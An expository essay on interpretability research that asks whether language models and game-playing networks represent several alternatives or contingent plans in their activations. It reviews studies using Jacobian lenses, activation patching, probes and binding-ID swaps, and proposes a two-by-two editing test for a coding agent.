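Other researchers disagree about whether a model reasoning in vectors keeps several answers under consideration. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares two accounts, one in which the model commits early to one answer and another in which several answers keep competing. Removing a single step of the vector reasoning could change the final answer, and early steps affected later ones directly, bypassing those in between. Either account could explain these results, since an early commitment can also affect later steps. To distinguish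 the accounts, the paper used yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently across repeated runs of the same prompt, and read out the probability of each answer at every intermediate step. However, probabilities near one half could mean that the model holds both answers or that it has not yet formed either.

A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a mixture collapsing inside a model that normally reads words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced a country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of two countries' input vectors,

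(1 − α)e(B) + αe(A).

They then measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the activations for the two pure inputs,

s = (h − h_B)·(h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²,

which is 0 for country B and 1 for country A. In early layers, s rose roughly in proportion to α. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them.

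At the blend that was most ambiguous on average, the middle-layer activations for individual sentences were mostly close to those for one country or the other. Averaging over sentences would have hidden this, and averaging over trials may have hidden a similar pattern in the monkey experiments. But ordinary text never contains a blend of two countries, so the collapse toward one of them may be how the model cleans up a strange input. The result also concerns what the model has read, not what it might do next.

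### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues carried out this experiment as part of a larger study of words that are active inside Claude without appearing in its output. Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final activation at position t′ changes when each number in the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly. The researchers averaged it over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 text passages:

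J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

They then apply the average to any activation h at that layer and convert the result into word scores with the model's own output matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ)h)).

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. The averaging matters because an activation might promote a word for reasons peculiar to one passage. The average identifies directions that generally make a word available, even if the model does not end up writing it. A low-ranked word may still be represented in some other form, and a score is not the probability that the word will appear in this text.

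For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, tries a similar prompt on a 34-layer Gemma model. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first from layer 22, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

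The lens has one direction for every token in the vocabulary, which is more than the activation has dimensions. There are therefore many ways to write an activation as a sum of these directions, just as adding equal amounts of v₁, v₂ and v₃ changes nothing in the two-dimensional example. Gurnee and colleagues look for a good approximation with few terms and no negative weights,

h ≈ a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ, where every a ≥ 0 and k is usually at most 25.

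The J-space is the set of all such sums. An activation's component in this space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, but it disproportionately influences what the model can report and its reasoning with unspoken intermediate steps.

### How many ideas fit?

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the J-space holds "only a few dozen concepts at a time". This figure counts active word directions, and many of them can belong to one idea, so the J-space may hold fewer separate options than the figure suggests.

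Gurnee and colleagues tested this by giving Claude lists of 80 words and checking at each comma which list words were among the lens's top 25. When the words were unrelated, about six of those Claude had already read appeared in the top 25 somewhere in the relevant layers, but only one or two appeared at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared once Claude had read the first few, including words it had not yet read. Claude was evidently representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate words.

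Related words in the readout, such as "merge" and "revert", are therefore weak evidence that the activation holds several options. As with the rhyme probes, the activation may represent only what the words have in common.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited replies to the study, contains different views on which way the count of 25 is likely to be wrong. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache consider it too high, because several words may describe facets of one object or scene. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems, point out that the lens misses concepts without a one-token name, so it could also undercount. This is a particular risk for options, because one such as "Revert the change and notify the author" has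 no token of its own. A lens that returns its separate words doesn't show that the two actions belong together, even if the network has stored that link. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe their readout as a flat collection of concepts that may be bound together in ways the lens does not show.

Several words can also be active because the model may need all of them. In his reply, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes how a model given "Michael Jordan" retrieves both "basketball" and "Chicago" before later text determines which fact is relevant. Both facts are true, and using one does not rule out the other.

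### Do rivals share the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether two ideas interfere with each other by telling Claude to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. At tokens where one topic was among the top ten words, the other was also among them 46 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent in a control that paired unrelated runs, so the topics hardly interfered with each other. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 instead of concentrating on farm animals, the fruit and the computed answer appeared at the same token only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in the control. A single activation can therefore hold two unrelated topics, but a calculation tends to displace other content. However, Claude had been told to keep both things in mind, and neither was an alternative to the other.

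The closest result to a weighted set of rival options comes from a simpler task, in which Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before Claude answered "Soccer", the lens ranked "Soccer" first. Across 14 categories, the lens usually ranked ten candidate answers in close to the same order as their scores in the model's output, and the match improved in later layers. This looks like 0.6r + 0.4b with more terms. But the reading comes from the last token before the answer, where every language model must have graded scores for the next word, so it does not show that the candidates were represented any earlier.

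In the examples where the model prepares further ahead, one option dominates. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and Claude ended the couplet with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", Claude wrote "morning light". This shows that a planned word shapes the line. But because the researchers supplied "light" themselves, the experiment gives no evidence of a second candidate, like the "habit" that accompanied "rabbit" in an earlier Claude model.

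Another prompt contained a series of choices between A and B, a statement that the last one had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to choose again. It also listed two strategies, repeating the last choice and switching, but only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present in the lens. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed the choice. The prompt had already determined which strategy to follow, so the model did not need to represent the other.

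The planning result is not yet well established outside Anthropic. Nanda and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and confirmed some of the main claims, but they could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results. Nanda suggests that the model may be too weak or that they may have made a mistake. In their test of two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, which he attributes to the questions being too easy.

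### Mixture, blend or vague idea?

Even a clean reading of 0.6r + 0.4b has more than one interpretation. The agent might hold two options, reverting and fixing. It might hold one blended option, such as reverting half of the change, whose direction happens to lie between the other two. Or it might hold one vague option, such as "do something about this code", which resembles both.

Researchers can add directions for the blended and vague options to the list of candidates. This helps if those directions differ at all from a weighted sum of r and b, because a decomposition that favours few terms would then choose the single direction over the pair. If the blend's direction is exactly 0.6r + 0.4b, no readout of that one activation can distinguish the blend from two separate options, and researchers have to look at what happens next.

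Repeated continuations from the same point would expose a blend, because the agent would keep reverting half of the change. They would not separate a mixture from a vague idea, since an agent with only a vague idea could also end up reverting in some runs and fixing in others. For that, researchers would need to remove each component in turn:

| What the activation holds | Repeated continuations | With r removed |
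|---|---|---|
| Two options | Full reverts and full fixes | Mostly full fixes |
| One blended option | Partial reverts | Partial reverts break down |
| One vague option | Reverts, fixes and other changes | Little change in the shares |

Removing b should do the opposite, and removing a random direction of the same size should do very little. The weights on r and b should also vary independently. Across many individual runs, the weights in a mixture would range from nearly all r to nearly all b, whereas in a blend they would stay near one fixed ratio. In a mixture, the share of runs that end in a revert would also rise with the weight on r.

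In the J-space study's counting experiment, Claude silently counted the characters in a line of 40, and the lens showed "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These might be competing estimates, but a single estimate of 40 would produce much the same list if the network represents similar numbers by similar directions, just as a probe for b read 0.3 when the activation contained only 0.6r.

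A network may also represent that something is unclear without representing the possible answers. In Qwen, Nanda and his collaborators found that Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean" often appeared in the lens at ambiguous points. One was the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," which could be prose or verse, and words like "song" and "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the researchers steered against these tokens, the model recognised puns and rhymes less often. The result is preliminary, and steering can disrupt a model in other ways. If it holds up, a probe for openness could partly be detecting a single signal that the text needs interpreting, active before the network has worked out any of the options.

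## Are stored alternatives tied to the question that decides between them?

A coding agent's activations could contain both "merge" and "revert" without recording which action goes with which test result. A vector that adds the two options can lose this pairing, which a contingent plan has to keep. To check for the pairing, researchers can edit one option before the test result arrives, then let the tests pass in one run and fail in another.

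### A two-by-two test

Suppose the agent normally merges after a pass and reverts after a failure, and nothing in its prompt tells it to. While it waits for the result, researchers replace the representation of merging in its activations with that of an unrelated action, such as printing the date. They force each result in turn and record what the agent does. Then they start again and replace the representation of reverting instead. An agent with a contingent plan should behave like this:

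| Edit before the result arrives | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Merge" becomes "print the date" | Prints the date | Reverts as usual |
| "Revert" becomes "print the date" | Merges as usual | Prints the date |

In the two matching cells, the result selects the branch that the researchers edited, so the agent's action changes. In the two non-matching cells, the result selects the unedited branch, so the agent should act as it would have without the edit.

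Researchers need results from all four cells. An edit that only makes the agent more likely to print the date would change its action in all four. If the agent has planned only to merge, there is no "revert" to edit, and only the top left cell changes. Most of the interventions described so far give a result for only one matching cell. For example, suppressing "rabbit" changed the end of Claude's couplet, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test a second condition in which the ending should have stayed the same.

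Even the right pattern in all four cells may not show whether the pairing is in the activations or the weights. The activations might store both actions without linking either to a test result, and the weights might determine which one is used when the result comes in. Deleting "merge" would then make a difference only after a pass, even though the activations never linked merging to passing. The transformers that Wu and colleagues trained to prepare sines for a possible later switch may work this way. Replacing "merge" with an unrelated action, such as printing the date, is a stricter test than deleting it, because nothing the network has learned about software connects that action with passing tests.

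Swapping the ties is an even stricter test. Researchers leave both actions in the activations and exchange only the information that links each action to a result. The agent should then revert after a pass and merge after a failure, which no sensible habit in the weights would produce.

### Working out the response afterwards

The main competing explanation to a stored plan is recomputation, in which the network stores neither action and, like a replanner, works out its response once the result appears. In the two-by-two test, such a network merges after every pass and reverts after every failure, however researchers changed its activations beforehand.

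A table with no changes is hard to interpret, though. The network may hold a second copy of the plan at another token position, which the edit missed. It may also both store a plan and recompute the response, with the new computation overriding the damaged copy. Researchers would need to show that their edit works in some other case before counting its failure as evidence of recomputation.

The agent might also prepare only partly, by assessing the risk of its change while it waits and using that assessment whatever the result. Editing the assessment could then alter its behaviour both after a pass and after a failure, even if it had prepared neither action.

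Recomputation can also produce the full pattern of a contingent plan if the prompt contains the policy. Suppose the user has written "merge if the tests pass, otherwise revert", and researchers edit the activations over the word "merge". An agent that consults the instruction only after seeing the test result will use the edited activations, so its behaviour will change only when the tests pass, just as it would if the agent had stored a plan in advance and researchers had edited that branch.

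### Two readings of one sentence

Garden-path sentences are the nearest case in ordinary language, because a later word settles a question about the earlier ones. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is what the politician signed if a comma comes next, but it is the subject of a new clause if the next word is "was". Readers usually expect the first structure and slow down when they meet the second.

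In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) asked whether language models represent one reading or both before that word appears. They studied Pythia-70m, a very small model, and Gemma 2 2B. They used sentences like the one about the politician and others like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was too long".

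They took their features from sparse autoencoders, which work much like transcoders but reconstruct an activation instead of imitating an MLP. To find the features that matter, they measured the model's preference between the two continuations,

m = p(",") − p("was"),

with a full stop in place of the comma for the guitarist sentences. They then estimated how much a feature with value a contributes to this preference as

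a × ∂m/∂a.

In Pythia, this picked out 65 features for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist ones. Many detect particular words, but others track grammar. One is active where a subordinate clause could end, and another is active on nouns that serve as objects.

On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous sentences. At least some sentences must therefore have activated features for both readings at once. If every sentence had activated features for only one reading, the two averages could not have added up to more than 100 per cent.

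Hanna and Mueller also changed the features on "bill", switching on those for subjects and switching off those for objects. They moved the end of the clause back to "signed" in a similar way. Pythia's preference then changed from the comma to "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

This shows that the features influence which word comes next, but that word is itself the answer to the deciding question. In the coding example, the equivalent would be changing how likely the agent thinks the tests are to pass. The two-by-two test instead measures what the agent does once it knows the result.

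In a further experiment that comes closer to this, Hanna and Mueller gave Gemma complete garden-path sentences and asked questions that depend on the final structure. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone else fed the boy. Gemma correctly answered 71 per cent of the questions about sentences like the politician one and 83 per cent of those about sentences like the guitarist one.

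The features the model used for these answers barely overlapped with those it had used to predict the next word. The overlap was 0.2 per cent for one type of sentence and zero for the other. Turning the earlier features up or down, for either reading, also made little difference to the model's accuracy. These results fill one column of the table, because every sentence ended up with the second, unexpected structure.

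That result fits recomputation better than a stored pair of readings. But Gemma may not have used grammar to answer, since the most important features in this task mostly promoted "yes" or "no" for reasons unrelated to grammar. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model neither repaired its earlier analysis nor built a new grammatical one. A fairer test of stored readings would require a continuation that depends on the structure, and would include sentences that resolve to each reading.

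### The opponent's reply in chess

In chess, the deciding question is what the opponent will do. A player who sacrifices a knight may have one follow-up ready if the opponent takes it and another if they move the king away. Chess has exact rules, so researchers can work out the right follow-up to each reply.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela). The full engine searches explicitly through possible moves, but they used only its policy network, a 15-layer transformer that chooses a move in a single pass. This network treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so every square has its own activation. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker one does not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and a rook then gives checkmate on h4.

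To find out which squares mattered, they made a small change to each board that altered the best move, then copied the activation at one square from the changed board into a run on the original. The square where the player's second move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any square not involved in the move or the change averaged only 0.55.

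The network also moves this information from the landing square of the later move to that of the first. Blocking a single attention link between these squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the later move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights. These results are strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

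However, this is evidence for only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles in which the opponent's reply was hard to predict, because the player's next move would then depend on that reply. This made the probing experiment possible but removed the question that would decide between alternative moves. The squares involved in the opponent's reply also did not stand out when the researchers patched them, perhaps because the reply was usually obvious.

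Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed up by looking for look-ahead along several lines at once. The study used puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3 and was then confident about the reply and the next move in both lines. Only 609 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to start with the other. An attention head that carries information back from later moves to earlier ones seemed to do so separately for each line.

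So Leela seems to represent two lines on one board. The rise in A's probability adds little evidence for this, because the two first moves share most of the probability, so anything that weakens B will tend to strengthen A. More importantly, Leela itself chooses between A and B, and Cruz allowed only one likely reply within each line. The experiment therefore compares two single plans and does not test whether one plan has different branches for different replies.

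*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how separate such lines are in a later version of Leela. It identified the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7 per cent of their combined total. In positions where Leela strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67 per cent on average, but those for the other move by only 2 per cent.

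This kind of separation would help researchers fill the non-matching cells, since they could damage one option without affecting the other. But here too the options are moves Leela can choose between, and no event outside the network selects one.

A network may also work out a line of play without following it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output did not. The later moves of the winning line were still represented and affected the output. Steering the network away from its preference for safe play restored the correct move in 71.7 per cent of these cases. Similarly, a researcher who read "revert" from an agent's activations could correctly identify what the agent had prepared but still mispredict what it would do after a failure.

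Chess has a more basic problem as a test of stored plans. Leela receives each position as a separate input and, by design, keeps no activations from its previous move. It has to recompute after the opponent replies, so an edit to its activations during one move cannot carry over to the next. None of these studies can therefore fill a cell of the table in its original form.

Researchers could adapt the test to a single pass by using positions where the best first move allows two replies, each with its own follow-up. If Leela ties follow-ups to replies, damaging one follow-up should make the first move less attractive, but not on a slightly different board where the corresponding reply is illegal. Repeating this for the other follow-up would fill all four cells. The deciding question would then be which reply is available, which the network would have to determine from the board.

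### A plan that lasts from move to move

Networks that play Sokoban carry information from one move to the next. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The agent's recurrent network keeps a persistent memory for each square and updates it three times per move, in steps called ticks. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

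To change a plan, they added the probe's direction w for the desired move to the memory g of the relevant square:

g → g + w.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take either a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They edited the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent towards the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer edited. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Edits based on random probes succeeded much less often, and their results varied widely.

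This experiment fills one matching cell, because the researchers edited the route the agent was going to follow and its behaviour changed. The other three cells stay empty because both routes were open throughout, so no later event selected one of them, and because the researchers supplied part of the alternative themselves.

Bush and colleagues also saw the agent revise its plans. In one level, it planned an obvious route for a box, which turned out to be blocked, and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the probes' predictions of what it would eventually do became more accurate over the extra ticks. The agent also extended routes for several boxes at the same time, but these routes are parts of one plan rather than alternatives, because all the boxes need to reach a target.

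In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined whether alternatives for a single box coexist in a network of the same kind. They found that individual units in the network's memory represent future moves directly, with separate groups for each direction. They then built a level with two equally good routes for one box, right and then down, or down and then right. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of moves.

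This suppression works through connections between the groups of units. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" groups, both routes stayed active. Revision in this network is therefore partly parallel and partly serial. Alternatives can coexist for a few ticks, but the network normally keeps one and erases the other. If something later blocked the surviving route, the network would apparently have to rebuild the alternative.

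Some of the network's units do not compete in this way. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second box's direction in long-term units well before it is needed. After the first box has moved, the direction passes to the short-term units that control the next action. The network therefore stores a two-step sequence, in which the first push is itself part of the plan. This resembles an instruction to act once a condition is met, but it has no second branch for the case where the push never happens.

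The same study provides unusually direct evidence that the network does not simply work out its plan from scratch at every move. At each move, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the plan units had carried over, but let the network recompute their values from the board. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the units not involved in planning lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing the same number of randomly chosen plan units by 41.3 per cent. This network relies on a stored plan, perhaps because three ticks per move leave little time to rebuild one.

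Sokoban would be a good setting for the full test if the game had some uncertainty. Bush and colleagues tried levels in which walls appear and disappear, and the agent adapted its plans. Researchers could make a wall appear in half of the runs, at a moment the agent cannot predict, and erase the detour from the agent's memory beforehand. If the agent had stored the detour for this case, erasing it should hurt the agent's performance only when the wall appears. The agent might first need training on such levels, since it has no reason to keep a spare route in the original game.

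### Defining a state by what could happen next

For language models, the closest match to the idea behind the table is a method that compares hidden states by how the model would respond to different possible continuations. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, give a model some text, save its hidden state h, and only then choose an operation k, such as a request to compare two facts or run a short program. The model's response is a probability distribution over what it writes next,

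σₖ(h) = p(y | text, k),

and the collection of responses to all the operations is the state's "signature". Two states count as equivalent if their signatures are nearly the same, even if the states themselves look different.

For the coding agent, the operations would be "the tests passed" and "the tests failed". The sensible agent's signature is "merge, revert", and the signature of an agent with the opposite policy is "revert, merge". The signature therefore shows which action goes with which test result, information that a probability distribution over actions leaves out.

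However, a signature does not show that the network has prepared its responses. Ma and colleagues obtain each signature by letting the model continue after the operation, so an agent that recomputed everything at that point would have the same signature as one with a complete stored plan.

To learn more about what the state contains, Ma and colleagues compressed it in four ways and compared how well each version predicted the signature. The first used one "shared" code for every operation, and the second used "local" codes, a separate one for each operation. The third mixed shared and local codes, and the fourth spread the code over many components. The comparison penalised complexity, and the shared code gave the shortest description in both of the models they studied in detail, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B.

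This result may slightly favour recomputation. If a network stored a separate response for each possible operation, local codes should describe it well. We would expect a single shared code if the network stored facts, such as the values of a program's variables, and worked out each response when the operation arrived. But a shared code could also contain a whole plan, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the network stores its responses or recomputes them.

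The shared code's advantage also came almost entirely from its simplicity. In Qwen, its average error was 0.341, against 0.343 for the local codes. The error is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between distributions with a maximum of 0.69 in natural-log units or 1 in bits, so all four codes reproduced the model's responses only roughly. In a check on 16 small networks whose internal organisation was known, the method identified 14 correctly. It misclassified one of the 12 networks without a shared code as having one, an error rate of 8.3 per cent, above the study's limit of 5 per cent.

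Their interventions are more directly relevant to the table. Ma and colleagues transplanted a code from one run into another, then checked whether the intended fact changed and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. These checks correspond to the matching and non-matching cells. The shared code did best on these two measures combined with a third, which penalised copying irrelevant details. Blocking the paths that carry the code removed about 75 per cent of the effect, compared with 15 per cent for similar control paths. But the transplants changed facts that the model could report or use, and no experiment swapped the actions it would take under two conditions.

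### Tags that link names to facts

One study fills all four cells and carries out the swap, but with facts instead of actions. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. They then asked which city one of them lives in. The question comes after the facts, so the activations over the facts cannot depend on which name it contains. The name in the question corresponds to the test result, and the two countries correspond to the actions.

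The researchers first replaced the activation of one country with that of another country from a different text. When they replaced France, the model's answer changed for Alice but not for Bob. This matches the pattern in the table, where an edit changes the answer only when the later question selects the edited item.

They then tested how the model keeps the pairs apart. Their hypothesis was that it adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country. In their notation, the activation of a country a in pair k is

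Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the tag. The names have tags of their own, and the model answers a question by finding the country whose tag matches that of the name. To estimate the difference between the tags for the two pairs, they subtracted the average activation of the first country from that of the second across many texts. They could then swap the tags by adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second.

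Swapping the countries' tags reversed the pairing. LLaMA 30B's accuracy fell from 99 to 0 per cent on questions about the first person and from 100 to 3 per cent on questions about the second. Swapping the names' tags instead had nearly the same effect. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped both sets, accuracy returned to 97 and 99 per cent, which makes sense if only the match between tags matters. Random changes hardly affected the answers.

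This is good evidence that language models can store a pairing in their activations and that researchers can edit the pairing separately from the items it connects. Feng and Steinhardt found tags that mark such pairings in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and tags from one task also worked in others. However, one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

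*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later traced the tags to a part of the activation that mainly encodes the order in which items appear. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a test that changes the tag at the name in the question. In the coding example, this would be like changing the result from a pass to a failure without changing the stored ties.

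The link to word order matters because a plan may never be written down. Alice, France, Bob and Thailand all appear in the text, so each has a token position where the model can attach a tag. An agent that privately prepares to merge after a pass has written neither the action nor the condition. It might still use tags of some kind, but researchers could not find them by looking for the first and second items in a list.

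### Instructions with an "if"

A written conditional instruction lies between a stated fact and a private plan. The prompt supplies both actions and the condition, but the model still has to carry out the right one later. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, used the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". After eight examples, the model saw a new number and had to complete the answer. They also used a version of the rule with the animals swapped:

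| Rule | Number above 5 | Number 5 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dog | Cat |
| Swapped | Cat | Dog |

The four combinations separate the condition from the answer, since "dog" can go with either a true or a false condition. The researchers took a run with the standard rule and a number above 5, where the answer is "dog". They then replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the activation from another combination and checked whether the answer changed.

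In Gemma 3 4B, the result depended sharply on the layer. In a narrow band of middle layers ending at layer 22, patching in an activation from a run with the swapped rule and a number above 5 left the answer as "dog", although that run would have ended in "cat". Patching in an activation from a swapped-rule run with a low number changed the answer to "cat" in at least 97 per cent of cases, although that run would have ended in "dog". The activation in this band therefore carries whether the condition is true, but not yet the answer. From layer 23 onwards, the patched model gave the answer from the run the activation came from.

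Other patches showed that the model evaluates the condition at the number, around layers 14 and 15, then moves the result to the last token. The same separation between condition and answer appeared in a larger Gemma model and in Qwen3-8B, and in six languages.

The model appears to recompute its action from the written rule, first determining whether the condition holds and then turning "true" into "dog". But all of these patches came after the model had seen the number, so they show how it uses the rule, not what it had prepared beforehand. It could already have stored the two actions with their conditions at earlier positions, over the rule or the examples, for the last token to retrieve. The study tests both rules with both outcomes, but it changes the rule by changing the prompt and never edits activations before the answer arrives.

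Thavarasa and Sukumar also searched for a general mechanism that links conditions to actions. They trained a small subspace of the activation to switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". It worked perfectly on that pair but almost never on a different one. Even when they trained it on two pairs together, it worked on a new pair, "fox" and "owl", in at most 1 per cent of cases. Without testing it on new words, they would have mistaken a direction that promotes particular words for the link between condition and action. Anyone who tries to swap the links in a coding agent's plan needs the same check, because a direction that turns "merge" into "revert" would reverse the agent's behaviour without changing any link.

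Researchers could combine this task with the tag swap from the work on binding. They would leave out the examples, which also reveal the rule, and edit the activations over the instruction before the number appears. Replacing "dog" with "fox" in those activations should change the answer only for numbers above 5, and swapping the two animals' tags should reverse both answers. If that worked, they could remove the written rule and give the model a situation where it has to decide for itself how to respond to each outcome, like the agent waiting for its tests. None of the studies described here has filled the table for a policy the model formed itself.
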